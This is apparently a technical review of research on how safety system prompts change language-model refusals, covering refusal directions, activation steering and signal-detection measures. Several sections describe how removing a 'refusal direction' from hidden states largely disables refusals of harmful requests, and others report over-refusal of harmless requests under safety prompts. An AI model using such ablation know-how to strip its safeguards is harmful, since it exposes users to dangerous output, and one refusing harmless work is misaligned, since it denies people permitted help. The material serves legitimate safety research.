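*SafeDepth* (2026) also supports the broader point that a model can represent harmfulness without refusing. A classifier that read the hidden states at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. Changes to later processing could still turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

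### Reasoning models

Researchers have repeated parts of the 2024 analysis on newer models, but apparently not the full comparison of harmful and harmless requests with and without a safety prompt. The closest study is by a different group. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, used three sizes of Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in a mode where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They placed one safety instruction before each request and another after it. For each layer $l$, they then averaged the last token's hidden state over the requests, with the instructions ($\mu_s^l$) and without them ($\mu_o^l$), and took the difference:

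$$v^l=\mu_s^l-\mu_o^l$$

They interpret $v^l$ as a direction of safety reflection and use it to strengthen refusals. But any two averages differ by some vector, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that a safety prompt moves all requests in the same way. Better evidence is that a vector computed from only 1,000 requests also helped with other categories of harm and with jailbreaks. All 1,000 requests were harmful, however, so the study can't show whether a safety prompt moves harmless requests in the same direction or changes the gap between harmful and harmless ones.

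In the same experiments, the researchers counted a model as aware of a risk if its reasoning contained words such as "harmful" or "illegal". With the safety instructions, the 14-billion-parameter model counted as aware in nearly all cases on four difficult test sets, but it refused less often. It still answered 18.2% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. In one example, a user asked for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for depression and schizophrenia. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not spread misleading information, looked for a compromise, and produced the post.

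The gap between awareness and refusal resembles the earlier finding that models can recognize harmful requests and still answer them. The measure of awareness is weak, though, because the safety instructions contain the words "harmful" and "misleading", so a model that merely repeats its instructions would also count as aware.

The results on harmless requests are also hard to compare with those from 2023. On XSTest, the safety instructions raised the F1 score of all three models, for example from 0.831 to 0.926 for the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 combines two kinds of error, so it can rise because a model refuses more unsafe requests, even if it also refuses more safe ones.

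Any method that looks only at the end of the input has a further problem with reasoning, because the model may write hundreds of tokens before it begins its answer. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked the hidden states of Qwen3-4B across tokens and layers, with reasoning on and off, in *When Thinking Backfires*. Harmful and harmless inputs were clearly separable in both modes. With reasoning off, refusal and compliance also became separable in the later layers, particularly at the marker that ends the user's message and in the empty space where the reasoning would have been. With reasoning on, the signals for refusal and compliance overlapped within the reasoning text.

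In this mode the model also gave more harmful answers, 22.9% compared with 15.4%. A safety prompt could therefore move the state at the last input token toward refusal and still have little effect on the answer, if later reasoning leads the model to comply. Yan and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the reasoning mode and not the safety prompt. They also took their harmful and harmless inputs from two different collections and did not match them by verb and length, as Zheng and colleagues had done in 2024. Some of the separation may therefore reflect topic or format.

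### Models that also process images

Evidence from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, is mixed. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) attributes unsafe answers partly to hidden states that do not distinguish well between benign and malicious requests. Its method trains a soft prompt together with a classifier that makes the two kinds of state easier to separate. These models may therefore struggle to recognize malicious requests, even if the text-only models of 2023 had no trouble with clear-cut questions.

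Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found a pattern closer to the original result in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. They asked the 13-billion-parameter version whether it would refuse or comply with a request and took the probability of refusal from its output. Safety instructions in the system prompt raised the average probability of refusal for both harmful and benign requests, without necessarily increasing the distance between the two distributions. Rewriting the request, for example by replacing an image with a caption, tended to increase that distance. Because the study measured output probabilities, it doesn't show that the hidden states moved in a common direction. Gupta and Tanwisuth report a similar pattern in the refusals of 13 models and caution that refusals don't directly measure whether a model recognizes harm.

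Safety prompts also still cause false refusals in some newer models. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), they increased refusals of benign requests, mostly when the model had to answer a question about an image. The rate reached 43.7% for Qwen3-VL on one test set, while the gains in refusing harmful requests were limited and inconsistent. Safety prompts don't increase false refusals in every model, though. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a system prompt that asked models to consider whether information combined from different parts of a long text could be harmful. The prompt made all three tested models safer, but its effect on 100 benign requests about sensitive subjects varied from model to model.

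## Intervening on the refusal direction

Zheng and colleagues' comparison can't show whether the movement of hidden states toward refusal causes the additional refusals. To test this, researchers alter the hidden states directly while leaving the text unchanged, and check whether the answers change.

Researchers can remove a direction from a model's hidden states or add it to them. If the model stops refusing after the removal, its refusals depended on that direction. If it starts refusing harmless requests after the addition, the direction is enough to cause refusal. Both tests need a control, because any large change to the hidden states can disrupt a model's answers. The usual control is a change of the same size in a random direction.

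### Adding and removing a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They estimated the refusal direction with a simpler method than Zheng and colleagues had used. They averaged the hidden states of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

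$$d=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat d=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The projection $h\cdot\hat d$ measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies along this direction. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it, and adding it means moving $h$ by some chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{removed}}=h-(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,\qquad h_{\text{added}}=h+\alpha\,\hat d$$

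Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, the harmful mean is (4, 3), and the harmless mean is (1, −1). Then $d=(3,4)$, with length 5, and $\hat d=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A harmful request with the hidden state (5, 2) has a projection of 4.6. Removing the direction changes the hidden state to (2.24, −1.68), whose projection is zero. The part perpendicular to the direction stays the same, so the model keeps most of its information about the request.

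In each model, Arditi and colleagues found one direction whose removal suppressed refusals of harmful requests and whose addition made the model refuse harmless ones.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with random controls on two newer models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Of 100 harmful requests, Phi-4-mini refused 95 before the researchers removed the refusal direction and 12 after, while Llama refused 87 before and 2 after. When they removed a random direction instead, Phi-4-mini still refused 94 and Llama 89.

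Adding the direction worked less well. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 72% in Phi-4-mini, but 45% of its outputs were now repetitive or garbled. In Llama, an addition scaled the same way raised refusals only from 1% to 10%.

It is also unclear what the direction represents, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones. Adding it could make a model refuse directly, or it could make the model process a harmless request as harmful and therefore refuse, and these tests can't distinguish between the two.

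### System prompts after the removal

Removing the refusal direction can also test how a system prompt works. If the prompt reduces harmful answers only by moving hidden states along that direction, it should stop reducing them once the direction is removed.

Arditi and colleagues' tables show that after the refusal direction was removed, the Llama-2 models still answered fewer harmful requests with a system prompt than without one. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the system prompt no longer reduced harmful answers.

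At least part of the system prompt's effect in Llama-2 must therefore act outside the removed direction. It is less certain that this part causes refusals, because the tables report attack success, which also falls if a model gives an evasive or useless answer. A system prompt that tells a model to be safe and respectful could change the content of its answers even if the model no longer refuses. One possible reason the model families differ is that Meta used safety prompts in Llama 2's training, through context distillation, so the model may have learned other responses to such text.

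An earlier experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat showed a different kind of redundancy. The researchers had identified a set of attention heads that could induce refusal. Arditi reported in a forum comment that the model still refused strongly when they removed these heads or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless request, and he concluded that other pathways could trigger refusal. But subtracting the average refusal signal extracted from the same heads did bypass refusal. Several parts of the model may therefore write a similar signal into the hidden states, which would explain why cancelling the signal worked better than disabling some of its sources. The system prompt results suggest instead that the model can refuse without the refusal direction.

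Yan and colleagues also looked for attention heads in Qwen3-4B that support refusal. With reasoning switched off, these heads attended to the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Removing them lowered the model's refusal signal more than removing random heads did. But the researchers measured this signal with a classifier on the hidden states, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour than a count of actual refusals would be.

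### More than one refusal direction

The second route could consist of other refusal directions. Showing that one direction can cause refusal doesn't show that it is the only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect. Instead of subtracting two averages, they used gradients to adjust a direction until adding or removing it controlled refusal well, with few side effects on other behaviour. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone with basis vectors $b_1,\dots,b_k$ contains every combination

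$$\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_kb_k,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

except the zero vector. With two basis vectors, for example, the cone is the wedge between them, and any direction inside the wedge can mediate refusal. The largest cones they found had five dimensions.

They also asked when two directions count as separate mechanisms. They consider two directions independent only if intervening on one leaves the other's effect intact. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because the later layers are nonlinear, so removing one direction early on can change how much of the other appears in later layers.

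*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals based on safety, missing capabilities, and underspecified requests. The directions were distinct, and those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest. But adding any one of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of every kind, including refusals of harmless requests. The researchers attribute this to a shared core of refusal features, with additional features that mainly shape how the model words its refusal.

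Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a similar combination of shared and specific parts. They compared refusals of harmful or sensitive requests with refusals of questions a model can't answer, such as a question about a person who doesn't exist. To control for topic and wording, they built 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt of each kind that the model should refuse, and a slightly edited version of each that it should answer. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and a version of each with extra refusal training.

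For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in hidden states between the refused prompts and their answerable counterparts. In the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical directions. They also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine $c$, as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ and $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, so they are not additional evidence of overlap.

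A further test showed that the overlap is lopsided. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions also separated knowledge refusals from theirs, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. If a safety prompt moves hidden states along the part that both kinds of refusal share, it might therefore also make a model decline more questions it is unsure about. The usual tests for false refusal could easily miss this side effect because they use harmless questions worded to look dangerous.

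Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. The cosines therefore apply to clear cases and could differ for borderline requests.

### Harmfulness as a separate direction

Zhao and colleagues asked whether the intervention changes refusal itself or the model's representation of harm. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's message and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole input. Adding the harmfulness direction could also make models refuse, so a rise in refusals doesn't show which of the two changed.

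They therefore designed a task called reply inversion, in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should produce different replies if they carry different information. In ordinary use, the model responds with the same words whether it represents a request as harmful or is about to refuse it. In the inversion task, steering along the two directions led to opposite behaviour. This is causal evidence that the model represents harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse, and it is stronger than the evidence from the clustering of hidden states at the two positions.

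Jailbreaks can exploit this separation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes Zhao and colleagues as finding that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the requests used to compute it differ in harmfulness and mostly also in whether the model refuses them. If a safety prompt moves the model's activations along this direction, we therefore can't tell whether it helps the model recognize harm or only makes refusal more likely.

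### A protocol that lowers refusal

Goel and colleagues measured how an unusual kind of safety prompt moves the hidden states and then reversed that movement, which none of the experiments above did. They studied posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The writers are usually looking for support, not asking for anything harmful, so a refusal can leave someone in distress without help.

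Goel and colleagues took 1,504 posts from a peer-support forum on Reddit, 1,500 from a social-media dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X. Eight chat models answered the posts with and without a protocol written in consultation with clinicians. The protocol distinguishes three levels of concern. At the highest, the model should express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, point to emergency help and a crisis line, encourage contact with someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe.

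GPT-5-nano, a language model, judged the answers without being shown which model or prompt had produced them. It counted three kinds of answer as a refusal: an explicit statement that the model can't help, a referral elsewhere without engaging with the post, and generic sympathy that would fit almost any post. It also checked each answer for 29 possible faults, including missed signs of danger, wrong information about resources, and agreement with harmful beliefs. Response risk is the share of answers with at least one fault.

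Without the protocol, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. The other models refused far less often, but their answers often had faults. The protocol significantly lowered response risk in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection, and lowered refusals in the models that refused most. For Llama-3.1-8B on the Reddit posts, risk fell from 55.5% to 2.6% and refusals from 12.9% to 1.4%.

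The researchers then computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. This direction still predicted which posts a model would explicitly refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama. With the protocol, both models' hidden states had lower projections onto this direction.

### Reversing the protocol's shift

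To test whether this movement caused the fall in refusals, Goel and colleagues used a reciprocal test. They measured the average drop $g$ in the projection when the protocol was present:

$$g=\overline{h\cdot\hat d}_{\,\text{without protocol}}-\overline{h\cdot\hat d}_{\,\text{with protocol}}$$

They then subtracted $g\,\hat d$ from the hidden states when the protocol was absent and added it when the protocol was present. Suppose the projection averages 10 without the protocol and 6 with it, so that $g=4$. The first intervention lowers the projection to 6 without changing the prompt, and the second raises it to 10 with the protocol still in the prompt. If the shift causes the change in refusals, the first should lower refusals and the second should restore them.

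For this they used all the posts that a model had refused and an equal number that it had answered, so half the original answers were refusals. When Phi-4-mini answered the Reddit subset again without any intervention, it refused only 35.3% of the posts. Sampling is random, so posts selected because of a refusal will produce fewer refusals on a second attempt. Goel and colleagues compared their interventions with this second run so that the drop would not be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

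The table shows the percentage of answers counted as refusals of any kind. The protocol condition for the Reddit posts also included automatically generated labels describing signs of distress.

| Model and posts | No protocol | Shift subtracted | Random shift subtracted | Protocol | Shift added back | Random shift added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Reddit | 35.3 | 15.2 | 32.8 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
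| Phi-4-mini, self-harm collection | 37.4 | 16.3 | 38.7 | 18.5 | 47.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi-4-mini, X | 39.9 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | 34.0 | 14.9 | 31.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-harm collection | 29.6 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X | 39.1 | 23.9 | 30.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

In all three collections, subtracting the shift lowered Phi-4-mini's refusals, adding it back raised them, and the random shifts did neither, as expected. The protocol's movement along the refusal direction is therefore a cause of the change in this model's refusals.

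It is less clear how much of the change this shift explains. On the Reddit posts, the protocol lowered refusals by 33.6 percentage points. Subtracting the shift without the protocol lowered them by 20.1 points (60% as much), but adding it back with the protocol present raised them by only 8.8 points (26%). In the other two collections, adding it back raised refusals above their level without the protocol, so the increase was more than 100% of the protocol's effect. These percentages therefore don't measure the portion of the effect that passes through the direction. One reason may be that the researchers applied the same average shift at every token, while the protocol can affect each hidden state differently.

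The test only partly succeeded in Llama. Subtracting the shift lowered refusals more than the random shift did, but the difference nearly disappeared for explicit refusals alone. On the Reddit posts, these fell from 18.6% to 6.2% with the shift and to 7.7% with the random one. Adding the shift back didn't restore refusals in any collection. Goel and colleagues suggest that the protocol also changes other things in Llama that keep it from refusing.

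Adding the refusal direction still makes Llama refuse more often when the protocol is present. The strongest addition tested raised refusals from 0% to 23% on a sample of the Reddit posts and from 0.5% to 70% on the posts from X. The protocol probably moves Llama so far from refusing that reversing the measured shift isn't enough to make it refuse. Some of that distance could lie along other directions in a refusal cone, which a projection onto one direction wouldn't capture.

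The choice of layer also weakens the result for Phi-4-mini somewhat. Goel and colleagues had chosen the main layer partly because it predicted refusals of these Reddit posts well. They repeated the test at another layer, chosen using only general requests. Adding the shift back still raised refusals from 1.7% to 8.2%, compared with 2.0% for a random shift. Subtracting it lowered refusals to 18.7%, but a random shift now lowered them to 24.0%, so much of the reduction no longer depended on the direction.

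### Prompting compared with steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states as it runs. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, both steering and prompting made the models engage with more posts, so the two methods can be compared.

The answers were very different, though. Removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated explicit refusals in both models, but response risk rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. On the Reddit subset, it rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama, whereas with the protocol it was below 3% in both. The models also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often after the removal, but did so in practically every answer with the protocol. Removing the direction suppresses refusals without guiding the model toward a good answer.

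Giving the models more information about the posts, but no instructions on how to respond, had a similar effect to steering. Adding only the labels that describe signs of distress cut Llama's refusals of the full set of Reddit posts from 12.9% to 1.2%, but raised response risk from 55.5% to 71.8%.

The reciprocal test also separates refusal from answer quality. When the researchers added the shift back in Phi-4-mini, refusals on the self-harm collection rose to 47.0%, above the 37.4% without the protocol. Response risk was still only 9.6%, compared with 35.3%, and 97% of the answers named the risk. Even the refusals had evidently changed, and a reply that declines but names the danger and gives a crisis line is much better than one that only declines.

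Steering can also damage the text. When the refusal direction was added at the highest strength, more than 60% of Phi-4-mini's answers in each collection were repetitive or garbled, compared with at most 2.5% with the protocol alone. The refusal rates at that strength therefore mean little.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering because it tests a detailed protocol against the removal of a single direction. A vector computed from the protocol's full average effect might carry more of its content. *Self-Guard* uses such a vector, and adding it strengthened refusals. But the vector includes the whole average movement that the safety instructions cause, so this result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the refusal direction.

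### From the protocol to ordinary safety prompts

The best evidence that a prompt works through the refusal direction therefore comes from one model, Phi-4-mini, and a prompt that made it refuse less. Most safety prompts are meant to make models refuse more, and for these the evidence combines results from different experiments. Zheng and colleagues showed that safety prompts usually move hidden states toward refusal, and Arditi and colleagues showed that moving hidden states in such a direction causes refusal. Ordinary safety prompts plausibly raise refusals at least partly in this way, but the two results don't establish how large that part is.

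Some effects of safety prompts clearly don't depend on the refusal direction. In Llama-2, a system prompt still reduced harmful answers after the direction was removed. In Goel and colleagues' study, most of the improvement in what the models wrote remained when the shift along the direction was reversed. The refusal direction seems to have more to do with whether a model declines than with what it says when it answers.

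A more direct test would apply the reciprocal method to an ordinary safety prompt, using both harmful and harmless requests. If reversing the prompt's shift along the refusal direction removed the additional refusals for both types of request, the direction would explain both the protection and the false refusals. If it removed only the false refusals, a better prompt could in principle avoid them and keep the protection. Zheng and colleagues' method for training soft prompts uses a related idea, moving harmful and harmless requests opposite ways along the estimated refusal direction.

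## Whether safety prompts sharpen judgment or only raise refusal

A model's answers can also help decide between Zheng and colleagues' two hypotheses. If safety prompts help the model recognize harm, refusals should rise mainly for harmful requests, but if they make it more willing to refuse, refusals should rise for harmless requests too. When refusals rise from 90% to 95% for harmful requests and from 10% to 18% for harmless ones, the percentages alone don't show whether the model's judgment has improved. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate an observer's accuracy from their bias, can be used to find out.

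### Discriminability and criterion

Suppose a model gives every request an internal score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. The theory assumes that the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and that those of harmful requests follow another with the same spread but a higher mean. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The refusal rates on harmful requests ($H$, for hits) and harmless ones ($FA$, for false alarms) are then

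$$H=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad FA=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The inverse of $\Phi$ is $z$, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.9)=1.28$. Applying $z$ to both equations and solving them gives

$$d'=z(H)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(FA)]$$

If $c$ is zero, the model makes both kinds of error equally often. A negative $c$ means it leans toward refusing. The table shows three invented models.

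| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 95% | 17.8% | 2.57 | −0.36 |
| Model C | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

Model B refuses more harmful requests than model A, but it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lowering model A's threshold for refusal would produce nearly the same results. Model C refuses as many harmful requests as model B and is better at telling the two kinds apart.

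The same change in refusal rate has a larger effect on $z$ near 0% or 100%. Going from 98% to 99% raises $z(H)$ by 0.27, about ten times as much as going from 50% to 51%. At exactly 0% or 100%, $z$ is infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating the rate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the same formulas and correction to measure how well models predict their own refusals.

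### System prompts in XSTest

The full refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted by hand in 2023 are enough to calculate $d'$ and $c$, though they didn't do so themselves. They tested two of their three models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with the developer's safety prompt and without a system prompt.

| Model | Safety prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
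| Llama-2-70b-chat | No | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | Yes | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | No | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Yes | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.46 | 0.08 |

In Llama 2, the prompt lowered the criterion and left discriminability about the same. It had little room to improve the model's responses to harmful requests, because the model already refused all 200 of them at least partly. Twenty-five of the harmless requests mention violence or crime in a safe context, such as a video game. The model fully refused 15 of these without the prompt and 24 with it. Without the prompt, the model explained why Hitler invaded Poland, but with the prompt it wouldn't engage with any question that mentioned Hitler.

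Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of safe requests to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts to words like "kill" and ignores the context that makes them harmless. They suggest that system prompts trigger this oversensitivity, often inconsistently.

Mistral's discriminability, on the other hand, rose by 0.77. The rise doesn't depend on how one treats partial refusals, since counting them as refusals gives an increase from 1.79 to 2.70. But the starting value rests on only two false refusals, and the calculation assumes that both kinds of score have the same spread. If the scores of harmful requests have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, measured in standard deviations of the harmless scores, and the means are $m$ apart, then

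$$z(H)=\frac{m+z(FA)}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.59$ and $m=1.98$, this equation fits Mistral's results both with and without the prompt. A lower threshold could therefore explain the whole change if scores varied less among harmful requests than among harmless ones, and two pairs of refusal rates can't rule this out.

Even if the improvement is real, the model may not have become better at recognizing harm. Mistral released this model without moderation, and it answered many harmful requests even though Zheng and colleagues found that its hidden states separated harmful from harmless questions. The prompt may have led the model to base its refusals on that existing distinction.

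Zheng and colleagues' counts for Orca-2, which also lacked extensive safety training, show a similar rise, from 4.45 to 5.34 with the correction. This rise is less reliable because Orca-2 refused no harmless questions without a safety prompt, so its starting value depends heavily on the correction. Zheng and colleagues also used different methods to count refusals of harmful and harmless questions. Safety prompts plausibly improve discriminability mainly in models that have only weakly learned to refuse, but this is not established.

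### Testing 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth examined the question in a much larger experiment. They wrote system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority:

- Answer: give a direct answer when it is safe.
- Refuse: decline requests that could enable harm.
- Clarify: ask about unclear intentions.
- Evidence: answer only with enough information.
- Hierarchy: follow higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict.
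- Source Isolation: don't obey instructions inside quoted or retrieved text.
- Safe Help: offer a safe alternative to a harmful answer.
- Transform: treat harmful text as material to summarize or classify.

Each family had three levels of clarity and three variants per level, for 72 prompts in total. Under every prompt, ten open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters received the same 600 harmful requests from HarmBench and XSTest and 250 harmless requests from XSTest. Three proprietary models, GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each because of the cost.

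Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three variants, which gave one value of $d'$ and one of $c$ for each combination of model, family and clarity level, or 312 of each. They then used a linear model to estimate how much each factor mattered. Their measure, partial $\eta^2$, compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation that remains unexplained:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

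| Factor | Partial $\eta^2$ for $d'$ | Partial $\eta^2$ for $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The model mattered far more than the prompt. Among the ten open models, average discriminability ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. A deployer who wants better judgment will probably gain more from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

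Prompt family explained much more of the variation in criterion than in discriminability. The average criterion was 0.302 under Refuse prompts and 0.553 under Answer prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, switching from Answer to Refuse prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

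Differences in discriminability were less consistent. Answer prompts averaged 2.46, significantly more than Evidence prompts (2.25) and Clarify prompts (2.28), but most other pairs of families didn't differ significantly. The direction of the differences also varied between models.

Partial $\eta^2$ somewhat exaggerates how much more prompts affect $c$ than $d'$. The gap between Answer and Evidence prompts is 0.21 in $d'$, not much smaller than the gap of 0.25 in $c$ between Answer and Refuse prompts. The standard error of $d'$ is also twice that of $c$, because $d'$ is the full difference between the two $z$ values and $c$ is half their sum. The agreement of all 13 models is therefore better evidence than the difference in partial $\eta^2$ that prompts mainly affect the criterion.

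The linear model also assumes that a prompt family has the same effect in every language model. If a prompt improved one language model's judgment and worsened another's, the two effects would partly cancel out and the rest would count as error. So a prompt chosen for one language model could still improve that model's discriminability.

The statistical tests also left out the condition without a system prompt because it has no clarity level. They therefore compare prompts only with each other, and the comparison with no prompt still depends on experiments like XSTest.

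The small samples for the proprietary models make their individual scores unreliable. The 28 requests that all 13 models received include only eight harmful ones, so a single request can change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The correction for extreme rates also caps the discriminability score at about 4.45 for one family and clarity level, even for a perfect model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 4.08 is therefore weak evidence that it discriminates better than the open models. The main result still holds for the ten open models alone, where prompt family had a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.063 for discriminability and 0.360 for the criterion.

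### Clearer instructions

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague safety prompts, explicit ones, and explicit ones with a fallback for doubtful cases. Models refused more readily at each step, as the criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363. The models' ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests (discriminability) did not differ significantly, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

The criterion may have changed simply because the clearer prompts contain more reminders to refuse. A vague Answer prompt says "Be directly helpful and answer the user's request when possible." The versions with a fallback add that the model should refuse clearly harmful requests or requests that would be unsafe to answer. Fallback versions in most of the other families also mention refusing or declining. The experiment can't separate the effect of these reminders from the effect of clarity.

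The fallback in the Refuse family is to ask a clarifying question in doubtful cases, and one version includes a warning against refusing harmless analysis, so the fallback isn't always stricter either. More precise wording could still improve discrimination if it addressed the cases a model gets wrong, but these prompts weren't designed around any particular model's errors.

### Answers that are neither refusal nor compliance

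$d'$ and $c$ only distinguish refusals from all other answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million answers into six types: compliance, refusal, clarification, safe help, hierarchy preservation and source isolation. These included answers to 2,520 items from IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. In all six planned comparisons, prompts matched to a type of answer made that type more common.

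| Type of answer | Under the matching prompts | Under all other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Refusal | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Clarification | 47.4% | 32.3% |
| Safe help | 6.75% | 2.77% |
| Hierarchy preservation | 9.12% | 1.32% |
| Source isolation | 0.96% | 0.23% |

So a prompt can change more than how willing a model is to refuse. The overall effect was modest, with a Cramér's V of 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most answers under Safe Help prompts still weren't safe help. Switching from vague prompts to prompts with a fallback had a smaller effect, raising refusals from 14.5% to 17.4% and lowering compliance from 46.0% to 41.0%.

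Counting safe help and clarification as non-refusals can badly misrepresent a model. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, offers a safe alternative for 35 and answers 5. It also refuses 5 of 100 harmless requests and answers the rest. If only refusals count as hits, then $H=0.60$, $d'=1.90$ and $c=0.70$, so the model looks reluctant to refuse and mediocre at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If safe alternatives also count, then $H=0.95$, $d'=3.29$ and $c=0$, so it looks accurate, with no bias toward refusing or answering.

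Clarification raises the same problem. A model that responds to a harmful request by asking about its purpose hasn't provided anything harmful yet, but the analysis counts the response as a miss. This may partly explain the lower discriminability under Clarify prompts.

The problem will probably grow as developers train models to avoid flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards safe and helpful answers. OpenAI's gpt5-r, which was trained this way, gave safer answers than OpenAI's o3, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. A measure based only on refusals could make such a model look worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones than it is.

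The labels are uncertain because they came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was given only the answer, without the request. It labelled each answer three times, with differently worded instructions, and all three labels matched in 75.1% of cases. The rest went to a further round of automatic judging. One person also labelled 105 answers from the three proprietary models and agreed with the final automatic label on 72. The automatic label matched for 18 of the 21 answers the person labelled as refusals, but for only 5 of the 27 the person labelled as safe help. Most of the other safe-help answers were automatically labelled as compliance.

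Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed these disagreements and found that some were the person's errors. But the estimated rate of safe help is clearly unreliable, and nobody checked the ten open models' answers by hand.

If judging errors are equally common under every prompt, they would shift all the estimates but would not create a difference between Refuse and Answer prompts. Comparing those two is therefore more reliable than any comparison involving Safe Help prompts, which produce more answers that are hard for the judge to classify.

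### A detailed prompt on a newer model

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested a long system prompt based on psychological crisis intervention. It covers self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence, with instructions to refuse gently, suggest a self-help step and refer the user to outside support. They ran Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest without a system prompt, with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and with the long prompt. The refusal rates below include partial refusals.

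| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
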